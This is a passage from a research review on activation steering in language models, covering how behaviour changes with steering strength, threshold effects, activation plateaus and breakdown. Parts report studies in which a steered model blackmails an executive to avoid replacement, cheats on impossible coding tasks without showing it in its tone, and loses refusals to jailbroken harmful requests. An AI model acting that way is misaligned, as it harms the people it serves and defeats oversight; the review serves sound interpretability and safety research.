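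The results depend on the vector's direction as well as its length. Lindsey injected random vectors into Opus 4.1, and the model began to detect them only when they were as long as a concept vector at strength 8. Even then, it detected them in just 9 of 100 trials, compared with about 20% for concept vectors at strength 2.

Macar and colleagues traced a possible mechanism in Gemma. Soon after the injection, some features respond more strongly as the injection gets stronger. Different features respond to different directions, and they suppress later features that otherwise make the model answer "no". The team also took pairs of concepts that the model usually detected and steered from one towards the other, then back. In 23.3% of pairs, the model reported an injection both times. A single "yes" direction could not produce this result, because if steering one way pushed the model towards "yes",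 steering the opposite way would push it towards "no".

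## Do the regimes come in the same order for every direction?

In the results so far, the regimes don't come in the same order for every direction. People often say that stronger steering changes the tone of the text first, then its topic, and finally makes the text break down. Some results fit this order, such as those for the gender-bias feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, which added a comment to the answer at a factor of 5 and replaced the subject at 12. But the Eiffel Tower feature changed the model's description of itself before it changed its business advice, and models steered away from the Assistant persona took on new identities before their prose turned mystical. A few style traits, such as double spacing, gained from strengths that ruined most other behaviours.

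These cases come from different models, prompts and measures, any of which could change the order. A fairer test keeps the model and the tasks the same and varies only the direction.

### Five traits in one agent

*Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (Yap, 2026) reports such a test on Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. It sends each token through only a few of its sub-networks, so about 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters are active at a time. The model worked as an agent on 50 tasks, with up to five turns per task. It could run code, search the web, read and write files, or ask the user a question.

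The five traits were autonomy, eagerness to use tools, persistence, risk calibration (roughly, boldness) and deference. For each trait, Yap wrote prompts that encourage it and prompts that suppress it, and passed the model's activations through a sparse autoencoder. A linear probe then learned a weight wᵢ for each feature, so that the weighted sum of feature activations predicted which kind of prompt the model had read. Multiplying each feature's decoder direction by its weight and adding the results gives the steering vector:

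v = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + …

Yap reports effects as Cohen's d, the difference between the steered and unsteered averages divided by their pooled standard deviation. Without steering, 78% of the model's tool calls were questions to the user. The table counts all other tool calls, with steering at every token position:

| Vector | Coefficient | Other tool calls per task | Cohen's d | Tasks with no tool call |
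|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.30 | – | 38% |
| Autonomy | 1 | 0.88 | 0.47 | 22% |
| Autonomy | 2 | 2.10 | 1.01 | 30% |
| Autonomy | 3 | 1.92 | 1.04 | 36% |
| Autonomy | 5 | 0 | −0.50 | 100% |
| Tool use | 1 | 0.72 | 0.32 | 52% |
| Tool use | 2 | 1.48 | 0.63 | 58% |
| Tool use | 3 | 4.00 | 0.39 | 26% |
| Deference | 1 | 0.44 | 0.12 | 58% |
| Deference | 2 | 1.22 | 0.76 | 46% |
| Deference | 3 | 0 | −0.50 | 100% |

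Autonomy and deference show what Yap calls a smooth inverted U, a steady rise that ends at a cliff. The cliff lies somewhere between coefficients of 3 and 5 for autonomy, and between 2 and 3 for deference. With autonomy steering, the behaviour changed in kind before the cliff. At a coefficient of 1, the model asked the user slightly more questions than it did without steering, although the difference was not statistically clear. At 2, it almost stopped asking and began to run code, which made up 48% of its calls, up from none without steering.

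The model asked fewer questions when steered with the deference vector, although the measure counts questions to the user as deference. Yap's prompts define deference as following instructions literally and not challenging them. A model that does this may have less reason to ask questions, so the vector could be making the model more deferential even though the measure shows a decrease.

### A failure followed by a new behaviour

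Tool use is the only trait for which Yap reports a recovery at higher strength. The share of tasks with no tool call rose from 38% to 58% at a coefficient of 2, then fell to 26% at 3, where 88% of the calls were web searches. Yap interprets this as a phase transition in which the model passes through unstable formatting into a new, stable mode, which would mean that breakdown is not always the last stage.

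The evidence for the recovery is mixed. Only the share of tasks without calls gets worse and then recovers. The average number of other calls increased at every step. Cohen's d dropped from 0.63 to 0.39 even though the average more than doubled, which means that the number of calls varied widely between tasks. The published figures imply a standard deviation of about 13 calls around an average of 4 at a coefficient of 3. With 50 tasks, that is possible only if at least one task had more than 40 calls. Dozens of searches within five turns look more like repetition, as in "happy happy happy", than like eager research. Still, 74% of tasks had at least one call, so a few tasks with very many calls can't account for the whole change.

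The share of tasks without calls is also a weak measure of coherence. An unsteered model that answers in plain text counts as a failure, just like one that writes gibberish, while a model stuck in a loop of searches counts as coherent.

### Vectors that only suppress

Persistence and risk calibration follow the third pattern, pure suppression. The vectors reduced questions, but the model did not take other actions instead. The best result for persistence was a small rise in other tool calls at a coefficient of 1 (d = 0.28), and higher coefficients only suppressed activity. For risk calibration, the best result was no change in other tool calls (d = 0.00), with 70% of tasks containing no tool calls.

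The persistence and risk vectors score highest on Yap's measure of autonomy. At a coefficient of 2, each reached d = 1.29, compared with 0.94 for the autonomy vector itself. The measure counts a task as autonomous if the model asks no questions, so a task on which the model does nothing also counts.

Yap concludes that all five vectors mainly move the model along one axis, from deferring to acting, although the vectors are almost at right angles to one another. Yap acknowledges that overlap between the measures accounts for some of this pattern. The tool-use and autonomy vectors both make the model act more, but one leads mostly to web searches and the other to a mixture of searching and running code.

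Neither the length of a vector nor the accuracy of its probe predicted which pattern it would follow. Risk calibration and tool use make the clearest comparison, because Yap took both vectors from the same autoencoder at the same layer. Their lengths were 22.45 and 23.84, and their probes explained 79.5% and 79.2% of the variance in the labels. One vector only suppressed activity, while the other produced a burst of searching. A probe can therefore find a direction that reliably correlates with a trait but has little influence on it.

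Yap also points out that at a coefficient of 3, the autonomy vector (length 10.58) still worked, while the deference vector (length 28.54) had collapsed. This is weak evidence against length as the explanation, since the longer vector failed. A better comparison is between autonomy and tool use. Autonomy had collapsed at a coefficient of 5, where the added vector was about 53 long, but tool use was still producing calls with an added vector about 72 long, one layer earlier. These results cover only five vectors, one model and 50 tasks, so length could still matter to some extent.

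### Literary first, strange later

Free text allows a more direct test of whether tone changes first. In *Activation Steering for Creative Estrangement*, Vechtomova, French and colleagues (2026) steered Llama 3.1 8B Instruct towards fiction that makes ordinary things seem strange, in the manner of the film directors Andrei Tarkovsky and David Lynch. They wrote 60 pairs of passages, each a bland and an estranged version of the same scene, and used these to make a contrastive vector of length 1 at layer 13. They steered only the generated tokens and gradually reduced the strength to zero by the 200th token. In Yap's experiment, steering only the generated tokens had no effect on autonomy.

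A judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored the stories from 1 to 5. Between coefficients of 2 and 6, the prose became more literary. Its score for register, or distance from plain prose, rose from about 1.8 to 3.3 and imagery from 2.8 to 3.5, while estrangement stayed between 1.2 and 1.6. At higher strengths the stories became strange, but they also became much less coherent:

| Measure | At 7.5 | At 8 |
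|---|---|---|
| Estrangement | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Originality | 2.9 | 3.75 |
| Disrupted syntax | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| Coherence | 3.8 | About 2.7 |

This fits "tone first", but the second stage isn't a change of topic and may not be the intended effect either. The estranged passages used to make the vector scored 4.42 for estrangement and 4.73 for coherence, so the target was text that is both strange and easy to follow. At 8, the judge may have scored text as strange when it was only damaged. A second judge, GPT-4o, reproduced the pattern, but it could have made the same mistake.

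These strengths are close to the best coefficient for the Eiffel Tower feature, about 7.5, which was applied two layers later in the same model. Two very different directions therefore caused problems at roughly the same relative strength. In Mistral 7B, the change came between 4 and 6. Vechtomova and colleagues suggest that a smaller model can tolerate less disturbance, but the two models are nearly the same size. Shorter activation vectors in Mistral would also make the change come at a lower strength.

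Steering with a negative coefficient didn't produce the same stages as steering with a positive one. The prose became flat and colourless, with the minimum score of 1 for originality and estrangement, and stayed fairly coherent down to a coefficient of −8. The order of the regimes can therefore depend on the sign of the coefficient, even along a single direction.

The team then made vectors from pairs in which both passages were literary and only one contained an impossible event. Used alone at layer 14, these vectors had no visible effect below a strength of 6. At 6.5 to 7, isolated strange phrases appeared in otherwise bland prose, and above 8 the model repeated sentences such as "She is a copy." With these vectors, no literary stage came before the change in content.

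Combining the two kinds of vector produced a regime that neither had reached alone. With the first vector at strength 6 and the second at 3 to 4.5, estrangement was mostly between 2.0 and 3.3, and coherence generally stayed above its level at strength 8. One story about public transport reads "The bus was late. The bus was early. The bus was now." The prose became plainer as estrangement rose, which partly reversed the change of tone that had appeared first with a single vector. Six human readers rated the combined stories stranger than those from the first vector alone (3.75 against 2.04 out of 5) and had no trouble following them.

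### Anger that stops being strategic

The behaviour can also change in kind without any sign of breakdown. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters who feel each of 171 emotions, and derived a vector for each emotion from the model's activations on those stories. It then steered an early, unreleased version of the model in a test where the model plays an email assistant at a fictional company. The assistant learns that it will soon be replaced and that the executive responsible is having an affair. Without steering, the model used blackmail in 22% of trials.

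Moderate steering towards anger increased blackmail. With stronger steering, the model instead told the whole company about the affair, which destroyed its own leverage. The blackmail rate would therefore rise and then fall, much like the trait scores for personas. It would fall because it counts only one of the things an angry character might do, not because the text had broken down. The model still carried out a recognisable plan, and exposing the affair is arguably the angrier choice.

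The same research gives a clear exception to "tone first". In programming tasks with impossible requirements, steering towards desperation made the model cheat more often, in some cases with no emotional language in its reasoning. Steering away from calm also increased cheating, but with outbursts such as "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT." Only steering away from calm reliably showed in the model's tone, so someone checking the text for signs of desperation would have missed some of the cheating.

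### The same vector on different inputs

Even with a fixed direction and strength, individual inputs can respond in opposite ways. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studies this in Llama 2 7B Chat with 36 sets of two-option questions, each about a different behaviour. The measure is

m = logit(matching answer) − logit(other answer)

where a logit is the score a model gives a token before turning scores into probabilities. An input is anti-steerable if m falls when the vector for the behaviour is added.

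Tan and colleagues found that a significant portion of inputs responded this way, partly because models are biased towards certain answer tokens, such as "A" over "B". An average can hide this. Suppose each unit of steering raises m by 1 on 70 inputs and lowers it by 1 on the other 30. The average rises by 0.4 at a coefficient of 1 and by 0.8 at 2, while m falls by 1 and then by 2 on those 30 inputs.

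Braun found that steering is more reliable when the differences between paired activations in the training examples point in similar directions, and when the positive and negative activations are well separated along the vector. If the differences point in many directions, their average is a poor guide to any one of them. Braun takes this as a sign that a straight line is often too simple a description of how the model represents a behaviour. The experiments used coefficients between −1.5 and 1.5 and did not include free-text generation, so they cover only the early regimes.

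An input can also be closer to a change of behaviour before steering begins. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) steered four open models to stop refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous. A contrastive vector raised Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's compliance with such requests from 84% to 92%, and its safety score on plainly harmful requests fell only from 0.97 to 0.93. When the harmful requests came with a jailbreak, a preamble written to get round the model's safeguards, the score fell from 0.55 to 0.27. Every method they tried lowered the score on jailbroken requests in all four models, even though the vectors were designed to preserve refusals of harmful requests.

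Their explanation is that a jailbreak moves the activations towards those for harmless requests. The same steering can then leave a plain harmful request within the range where the model refuses but move a disguised one out of that range. Goyal and Daumé chose one strength for each method, so they don't show how the gap between the two kinds of request changes as steering gets stronger.

### Crowded features change behaviour sooner

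Features for the same behaviour can also need very different coefficients. *Look Before You Steer* searched for the smallest coefficient at which a feature raised a model's refusal rate by 10 percentage points. Within a single layer of the smaller Gemma 2, that coefficient ranged from 2 to 10 among the features that produced that increase.

Features whose decoder directions lie close to many others tended to need smaller coefficients. If two directions of length 1 have a cosine of c, adding α times one also moves the activation by αc along the other. When the neighbouring features also promote refusal, this adds to the effect. Anthropic similarly conjectured that a single feature needs a strong clamp because the features usually active alongside it stay inactive. Here, though, steering with a feature that has many close neighbours also activates some of those other features.

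Crowding is a rough guide at best. It predicted the order in which features reach the threshold but not the coefficients at which they reach it, and the relationship weakened in late layers. In a Qwen 3 model, it helped to predict whether a feature would work but not how much steering a working feature needed. It also doesn't predict what the model does after the threshold.

### A weaker version of the order

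Breakdown at the highest strengths is the most consistent part of the sequence. It happened with contrastive vectors, with single features and, judging by the absence of tool calls, with two of Yap's traits. Only the tool-use vector appeared to recover, and its runaway searches make that recovery doubtful. However, breakdown doesn't always come after the intended effect. The toxicity vector damaged summaries before it made them toxic, and the "primary" feature in Gemma had no visible effect until the model began repeating "school".

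The earlier stages depend much more on the direction. A vector made by contrasting literary and plain prose changes the register first, presumably because register accounts for much of the difference between the two sets. A vector for desperation can change what a model does without changing its tone. The prompt also matters, as the Eiffel Tower feature showed.

A weaker version of the order fits more of the free-text evidence. At low strengths, the answer still suits the prompt but leans towards the steering direction. At higher strengths, it follows the direction and suits the prompt less well, as in the pretzel recipe with a bridge in it or the summary with invented good news. At still higher strengths, it neither suits the prompt nor follows the direction. Some directions skip the first or second stage, and Yap's two suppressing vectors may skip both.

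## Are the changes real jumps, or smooth curves that cross a threshold?

Steering Llama with the Eiffel Tower feature at a coefficient of 8 left its business advice almost unchanged, but at 11 the advice clearly mentioned the tower. These two outputs don't show whether the change between them was abrupt or gradual.

In many models, a true jump is impossible. Jones (2026), in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, points out that the dense models in that study, which use all their weights for every token, consist entirely of smooth operations. A tiny increase in the coefficient can therefore change the next-token probabilities only by a tiny amount. A mixture-of-experts model can jump, because a tiny change can send a token to a different sub-network. The burst of web searches that Yap calls a phase transition came from such a model, so it could be a real jump, but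 Yap tested only whole-number coefficients, which are too far apart to tell.

For dense models, the remaining question is why some changes are so steep. Steering may shift each token's score steadily, with behaviour switching only when one token's score overtakes another's. Or later layers may counteract a small push but not a larger one.

### Three regimes from three straight lines

The softmax function turns a model's logits, its scores for the possible next tokens, into probabilities by raising e to the power of each one and dividing by the total. Suppose there are only three tokens, and steering with coefficient α gives them these logits:

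- "the": 3
- "bridge": α
- "gate": 1.5α − 2

| α | "the" | "bridge" | "gate" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.7% | 4.7% | 0.6% |
| 3.5 | 25.4% | 41.9% | 32.6% |
| 8 | 0.1% | 11.9% | 88.0% |

The logits for "the" and "bridge" are equal at strength 3, and those for "bridge" and "gate" are equal at strength 4. A model that always picks the most likely token would write "the" below 3, "bridge" between 3 and 4, and "gate" above 4. Its output would switch abruptly at 3 and 4, although every logit changes linearly with strength and nothing special happens inside the model at those points.

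The probability of "bridge" also peaks, at about 42% near α = 3.8, then falls as the probability of "gate" grows, even though the logit for "bridge" keeps rising throughout.

### A theory built on straight lines

Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that this pattern is general in a simplified language model. The model assigns each context its own vector h, and a single matrix W turns that vector into logits. Steering changes the logits from Wh to

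W(h + αv) = Wh + αWv

so each logit is a straight line in α, as in the example. There are no layers after the steering, so the theory shows what can happen without any nonlinearity from them.

The proofs also need strong assumptions. The vocabulary must divide into concepts of equal size that share no tokens, and each context must contain tokens from only one concept. A token must have one probability after contexts from its own concept and a lower one after all others, and the model must have learned these probabilities perfectly. As the paper acknowledges, most real contexts mix several concepts, and abstract concepts rarely match a fixed set of words.

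Under these assumptions, if p(z) is the unsteered probability of token z, its steered probability is

p(z)e^(αM(z)) / Σ p(z′)e^(αM(z′))

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. M(z) is the average log-probability of z after the positive contexts minus its average after the negative ones, so it measures how strongly the contrast favours that token. In the three-token example, M would be 0 for "the", 1 for "bridge" and 1.5 for "gate".

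**Token probabilities.** As the coefficient grows, most tokens become more likely up to a point and then less likely. The tokens with the highest M keep rising, and those with the lowest keep falling. Tokens from the target concept peak at higher coefficients than other tokens do, so there is a range where the concept is becoming more likely but no single word dominates. Where each token peaks also depends on the context. This fits the Eiffel Tower results, where a coefficient that worked for one prompt ruined the output for another.

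**Concept probability.** The average change in probability over the tokens of a concept C is

Δp(C) = [tanh((ν(α) + r)/2) − r′] / (2|C|)

Here |C| is the number of tokens in the concept, r and r′ are constants for a given context and concept, and tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The target concept's probability always increases with α. The formula doesn't guarantee a neat S-shaped curve, because ν also depends on α and could bend it. In the example, ν hardly bends the curve. For positive α, the log of the ratio of the combined probability of "bridge" and "gate" to the probability of "the" has a slope that stays between 1 and 1.5. The combined probability rises from 5% at α = 0 to 75% at 3.5 and 99.9% at 8.

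Other concepts can decline steadily or vanish at both extremes. The paper's text says that the latter kind return to their unsteered level, but its formula gives them a final probability of zero.

**Cross-entropy.** This is the logarithm of perplexity, so higher is worse. Near α = 0, it increases by approximately

½ α² × (average variance of M)

where the variance is taken over the tokens the model might produce in each context. There is no term in α itself because the perfectly trained model is already at the minimum. In the three-token example, the increase is 0.0087 at α = 0.5 and 0.0415 at α = 1. Doubling the coefficient multiplies the damage by nearly five, slightly more than the square law predicts, because the law is exact only close to zero.

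On this account, even the weakest steering does some damage, but at first too little to notice. Claude 3 Sonnet's exam scores look flat between steering factors of −5 and 5, but there could be slight damage in that range that the test missed, because it is noisy and counts only right and wrong answers.

### Tests on eleven models

Taimeskhanov and colleagues then steered eleven real models, ranging from a one-layer network with 9 million parameters to Qwen 3 with 8 billion. The others came from the GPT-2, Gemma 3, Llama 2 and Mistral families. For each of 12 concepts, including joy, evil, lying and medicine, they made a contrastive vector from 500 texts that express the concept and 500 that don't.

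The token curves mostly matched the theory. The team plotted the probabilities of the eight tokens most likely at a coefficient of 200. Most rose and then fell, while a few kept rising. At middle layers, these tokens usually fit the concept, such as "murderous" for evil and "laughter" for joy. At early layers, they were related to it less often.

The theory predicts that the tokens with the highest M will dominate at large coefficients. This held when the team steered the final layer, but generally not when they steered intermediate layers. The later layers must therefore have done more than transmit the effect of steering linearly.

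To measure concept probability, the team sampled 32 completions for each of 12 prompts at every strength, and Gemma 3 12B then judged whether each completion expressed the concept. The curves were mostly S-shaped, but in the appendix the team describes the prediction as only partially verified, "more often true than false". Early layers gave erratic curves, Llama 2's curves were less consistent than those of the other models, and the curves for lying were less clean than those for joy. At some strengths the most likely token was a dash or full stop, which interrupted the rise.

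Another deviation came from the judge. When the team steered the smallest Gemma model towards evil, concept probability rose early, dipped and then rose again. The early answers contained words such as "cold" and "sad", which the judge had counted as evil. After the team gave the judge examples of sadness and gibberish that should not count as evil, the early rise largely disappeared.

The judge's instructions may also explain why these curves keep rising where Bas and Novak's fall. Taimeskhanov and colleagues told the judge to accept any word linked to the concept, even in nonsensical text, so a page of "evil evil evil" would pass. The same change in the model could therefore produce an S-shaped curve under one scoring rule and an inverted U under another.

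The prediction for cross-entropy was the most accurate. For every model, cross-entropy on a million tokens of web text followed a U shape around a coefficient of zero, then levelled off at very large coefficients.

### Steering and examples add up

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) provide separate evidence for straight-line scores in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. They asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct whether it would make statements typical of a persona, such as a psychopath or a moral nihilist. Before the question, they gave it up to 128 examples of answers that fitted the persona. They also steered the model with a contrastive vector, and recorded the probability of such an answer.

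Their model uses log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of one answer divided by that of the other. With N examples and a steering coefficient α, it is

log-odds = aα + b + γNᵏ

where a, b, γ and k are numbers fitted to each persona. The exponent k is there because each further example adds less than the one before. Fitted to part of the data, the formula predicted the model's average probabilities at other steering strengths with a correlation of 0.98.

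An invented case shows how this creates a border between two kinds of behaviour. With a = 1, b = −4, γ = 1 and k = 0.5, and no steering, the persona becomes the more likely choice after 16 examples, where the log-odds reach zero. A steering coefficient of 1 reduces this to 9 examples, and a coefficient of 2 reduces it to 4. Bigelow and colleagues predicted the real crossing points with a correlation of 0.97.

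The formula is smooth, although they describe the resulting shifts as sudden and dramatic. To go from a probability of 10% to 90%, the log-odds must increase by 4.4, so the coefficient must increase by 4.4/a. If a is 1, that increase covers most of a range from 0 to 5. If a is 20, the increase is about 0.2, and the change will look like a jump in almost any experiment.

The straight-line relationship held only for coefficients between −3 and 3 for three of the personas, and between −1.5 and 1.5 for the other two. The team fitted averages over many questions, which can look straighter than the response to any one question. The model also chose between "Yes" and "No", so the results don't show what it would write freely.

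### How smooth changes come to look sudden

Sampling can hide a gradual change until it is well advanced. Taimeskhanov and colleagues point out that a concept's tokens can become much likelier while staying too rare to appear in a sample. If the probability of "bridge" rises from one in a million to one in ten thousand, its logit has moved a long way, but the word will probably still not appear in the text people read.

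Some sampling methods go further and remove unlikely tokens. In the three-token example, the most likely token always has at least a third of the probability, so the 30% cut-off that Turner and colleagues set would leave only that token. The output would switch from "the" to "bridge" at exactly 3, even though the two tokens are equally likely there.

Answer length also matters, as it did with the wedding vector. If a tower word has a 0.1% chance of appearing at each position, about 4% of 40-token answers will contain one, assuming the positions are independent. At 1% the figure is 33%, and at 5% it is 87%. A tower word can therefore become very likely to appear somewhere in the answer while remaining unlikely at each position.

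The positions are not independent, however, because the model's earlier output becomes part of its input. The results of Bigelow and colleagues suggest how this might work, if a model's own sentences affect it the way examples in its prompt do. Suppose steering makes the odds that the first sentence is about the tower even. A first sentence about the tower might then raise the log-odds for the next one to 2, a chance of 88%, while a first sentence about something else might lower them to −2, a chance of 12%. Most answers would then be either largely about the tower or largely free of it. Slightly stronger steering would change the number of answers in each group more than the answers themselves.

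Jones shows that feedback can make behaviour sensitive to small changes even when the model itself is smooth. The experiment fed the average of all token vectors, weighted by their probabilities, back into a half-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model instead of a single chosen token. Jones also added a vector for philosophical text at every position. At strengths of about 6% to 8% of the typical activation length, the loop sometimes settled into a repeated phrase and sometimes wandered chaotically. Small changes in strength or sampling temperature could switch it between these behaviours or change the phrase it repeated.

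In that model, steering increased sensitivity mainly through competition between next tokens, which is strongest when the leading tokens are nearly tied. The three-token example also changes regime at a near-tie. But ordinary generation samples whole tokens and keeps adding them to its context, so the strengths at which Jones's loop changed don't apply to it.

Scoring answers in whole numbers from 0 to 2 can make a smooth change look like a jump. For example, if fluency declines steadily with steering, from 1.6 to 1.2, 0.8 and 0.4, a judge who rounds to whole numbers would give 2, 1, 1 and 0. If concept inclusion and instruction following both stay at 2, the harmonic mean of the three scores would be 2, 1.5, 1.5 and 0, which hides the steady decline.

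An answer can change suddenly even if nothing jumps inside the model. Averaging over prompts, however, can make sudden changes look gradual. If every prompt switched abruptly but at a different steering coefficient, the average would still rise gradually.

### Plateaus in the later layers

Other experiments have found a sharp response before softmax, sampling or scoring can affect it. These experiments usually change an activation early in the network and measure how much the output changes, rather than steering towards a behaviour.

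In *Interim research report*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) took the last token's activation after the first layer of the smallest GPT-2 model (2019) and rotated it in a random direction without changing its length. The output barely changed until the rotation reached about 40°. They call this flat region an activation plateau, and they found none when they started from a randomly generated activation.

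The main measure, KL divergence, compares two probability distributions. It always grows slowly at first, for the same reason that cross-entropy does in the theory above, so a flat start is weak evidence. The contrast with random activations is more convincing because both cases used the same measure.

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, avoided the problem by measuring distance between activations after the last layer, before the softmax. They took two prompts that differ only in the last word, such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same prompt with "in" instead of "very". Then they moved the last token's activation in equal steps from one prompt's value to the other's, again after the first layer. The output stayed close to that of the first prompt, changed rapidly somewhere in the middle, and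 then stayed close to that of the second. If the rest of the network were linear, the output would also have moved in equal steps.

The difference between the logits of the two prompts' top predictions followed a similar curve. In the three-token example this difference would be a straight line, so competition between tokens can't be the whole explanation. The result also depended on meaning. The output changed at a nearly constant rate between "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust".

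Training seems to create these plateaus. The curves were close to straight in models with random weights, and became sharper with more training and in larger models. Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in several other model families, but not in Gemma.

Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation plateaus*, looked for the cause of the plateaus in GPT-2 Large. A transformer layer has an attention block, which moves information between positions, and an MLP block, which processes each position separately. The plateaus remained when they held the outputs of all the attention blocks fixed during the change from one prompt to the other, but disappeared when they held the outputs of the MLP blocks fixed instead. The curves were almost the same in a version of the model without normalization layers, although that version had been fine-tuned from one that had them.

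They also found that the plateaus became flatter and the boundary sharper with each layer. They explain this by proposing that the MLPs respond most strongly near the boundary, and that this effect roughly multiplies from layer to layer. If each of ten layers enlarged a small difference near the boundary by 20%, the difference would grow to about six times its original size.

### Do plateaus explain the regimes?

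The size of the plateaus makes them a plausible explanation. Adding a vector at right angles to an activation rotates the activation by an angle whose tangent is the relative strength. The Eiffel Tower feature began to change answers at a relative strength of 0.5 to 0.65, which would be a rotation of 27° to 33°.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) steered at similar angles in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*. They rotated activations at layer 2 of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and prompted it with "The other day I met someone who". With a rotation of 20° towards a feminine direction, the model wrote about a woman with earrings, and with 30° towards poverty, it wrote about a man with no money for food. These are only examples, but they show that a rotation of this size can change what a story is about.

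The main experiments in that study also suggest that the later layers respond more readily to some directions than to others. In six models, including Gemma 2, the team compared pairs of directions with mixtures of the two. They modelled the response to a push as depending on the sum

w₁|x₁|ᵖ + w₂|x₂|ᵖ

where x₁ and x₂ are the parts of the push along each direction and w₁ and w₂ are weights. If p is 2, the model is no more sensitive to the two directions than to a mixture of them, once each is scaled by its own sensitivity. For random directions, the median p was 2.02. For contrastive ones in Gemma 2, it was 2.30, so a mixture had to go further before the output changed.

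The difference is consistent but small. With p at 2.30, an even mixture needs a push only about 5% longer than either direction alone does. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim argue that this is probably an underestimate, because contrastive vectors only approximate the directions the model uses. In a toy network where they knew the true directions, p was between 3 and 3.4, which means a push 12% to 15% longer.

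They interpret the pattern as error correction. When a model stores more features than it has dimensions, some features must overlap, so it would help if the model ignored small, accidental activity while still responding to real features. But they also say the plateaus might reflect a more general robustness, or a tendency to pull unusual activations back towards ordinary ones.

Earlier evidence that some directions are special was less secure. Heimersheim and Mendel found that GPT-2 was more sensitive to a push towards another real activation than to a random push. Heimersheim became less confident in this finding after *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) introduced a better kind of random direction for comparison. Autoencoder features could have a larger or smaller effect than these new random directions, depending on the autoencoder.

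It is also unclear whether a strongly steered activation still has a plateau around it. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, built artificial activations from autoencoder features and found no plateaus like those around real activations. If a large clamp has a similar effect, the model may dampen the first part of the change in activation but not the rest.

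The plateau experiments differ from ordinary steering in ways that probably make the effect stronger. Most of them change the activation after the first or second layer, so nearly the whole network is left to sharpen the response, while steering usually starts near the middle. When Janiak and colleagues changed the activation after layer 7 of a 28-layer Qwen 2 model, they still found a clear jump, but it was smoother. They also moved between two activations produced by real text, whereas steering can push an activation well beyond any that ordinary text produces.

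Bigelow and colleagues found straight lines, which are also hard to reconcile with wide plateaus. If the later layers dampened the effect of small steering vectors, the log-odds should have been flat near zero steering strength before rising. Averaging over questions may have hidden this, or their vectors may have acted at layers where plateaus are weak. Both explanations for regimes may well be partly right, with competition between tokens accounting for many of the changes at moderate strengths and the MLPs making some of them steeper.

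### A measurement that would separate the two

The most direct test is to record logits on fixed text as the coefficient increases. The Eiffel Tower feature is convenient for this because the unsteered Llama would normally describe itself as a large language model, while the steered one called itself a large metal structure. An experimenter could ask "Who are you?", supply the opening "I am a large", and compare the logits of "language" and "metal" at coefficients from 0 to 12, in steps of 0.1. The model would generate no text, so sampling, judges and feedback could not affect the result.

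If the difference between the two logits changes linearly with the coefficient, the change of identity is a threshold effect. The slope at low coefficients should then predict where the change happens and how wide a range of coefficients it covers. Suppose the log-odds of "metal" against "language" start at −8 and rise by 1 for each unit of coefficient. The two tokens should be equally likely at a coefficient of 8, and the share of "metal" between them should rise from 10% to 90% between about 5.8 and 10.2. If that rise happened between 8 and 8.5 instead, the slope there would have to be nearly nine times the initial slope, and only the layers after the steering could have caused the increase.

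Both the MLP blocks and normalization in those layers can bend the line, so a bend alone would not show which part was responsible. To find out, the experimenter could repeat the sweep with the outputs of the later MLP blocks held at their unsteered values, much as Shinkle and Heimersheim did. If the steep section disappeared, the MLPs would be the likely cause. In a mixture-of-experts model, the experimenter would also need to record which sub-networks process each token, because a change there could produce a true jump.

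The same sweep should cover many prompts, with a separate curve for each, because averaging could smooth out a real bend. Generating full answers at the same coefficients would then measure how much text generation adds to the effect. If the logits moved in straight lines but the answers still switched within a much narrower range of coefficients, the extra sharpness would have to come from sampling and from the model conditioning on its own earlier output.

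## Why does the text break down at extreme strength?

A mathematical proof partly explains why text breaks down under very strong steering at every token position. As the steering coefficient grows, the output depends less on the prompt, and in the limit it depends only on the steering vector. But text breaks down at strengths well short of this limit, so the proof doesn't explain how the breakdown begins.

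### The limit of a very large push

Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove this result for a full transformer, without the assumptions about concepts and vocabulary that their simplified model needs. If R(α) is the sum of everything that the layers after the steering add to the residual stream, the vector that reaches the end of the network is

h + αv + R(α)

The argument has three steps:

1. R(α) can't grow indefinitely. Each later layer reads a normalized copy of the stream, which stays the same size however long the stream becomes, so there is a ceiling on what the layer can add.
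2. The term αv has no ceiling, so at a large enough coefficient it outweighs both h and R(α).
3. The final normalization layer removes the length and keeps the direction. The usual version, RMSNorm, divides the vector by its length, multiplies it by a constant, and scales each entry by a learned weight. Its output therefore tends to LN(v), the normalized steering vector.

The output matrix W turns this vector into logits, so the logits tend to

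LN(v)Wᵀ

The prompt affects the calculation only through h and R(α), and neither appears in the limit, so the limit does not depend on the prompt. Similarly, as the coefficient becomes large and negative, the result approaches LN(−v)Wᵀ.

The final vector can be slow to align with the steering vector v as the coefficient grows. Suppose h and R(α) add up to a vector of length 100, at right angles to a v of length 1. The final vector is then 45° away from v at a coefficient of 100, about 6° away at 1,000, and about half a degree away at 10,000.

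The prompt also loses influence in layers before the last. At a large coefficient, the normalized vector at every position is nearly LN(v), so attention gets almost the same information from each position.

The proof requires the steering vector to be added at every position. This may help explain why GPT-2-XL's text stayed coherent with the anger vector at a coefficient of 2,000 but broke down with the wedding vector at 100. The anger vector changed only two positions, while the wedding vector came from phrases of up to seven words, so it would have changed most positions in the eight-word prompt.

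Normalization also explains why cross-entropy levels off at large coefficients. In a real transformer, it keeps the logits from growing without limit, so the next-token probabilities approach fixed values and stronger steering barely raises the average cross-entropy on a test text. The simplified model has no normalization, so its logits keep growing. In the three-token example, its cross-entropy would eventually rise by about 1.44 for every further unit of coefficient.

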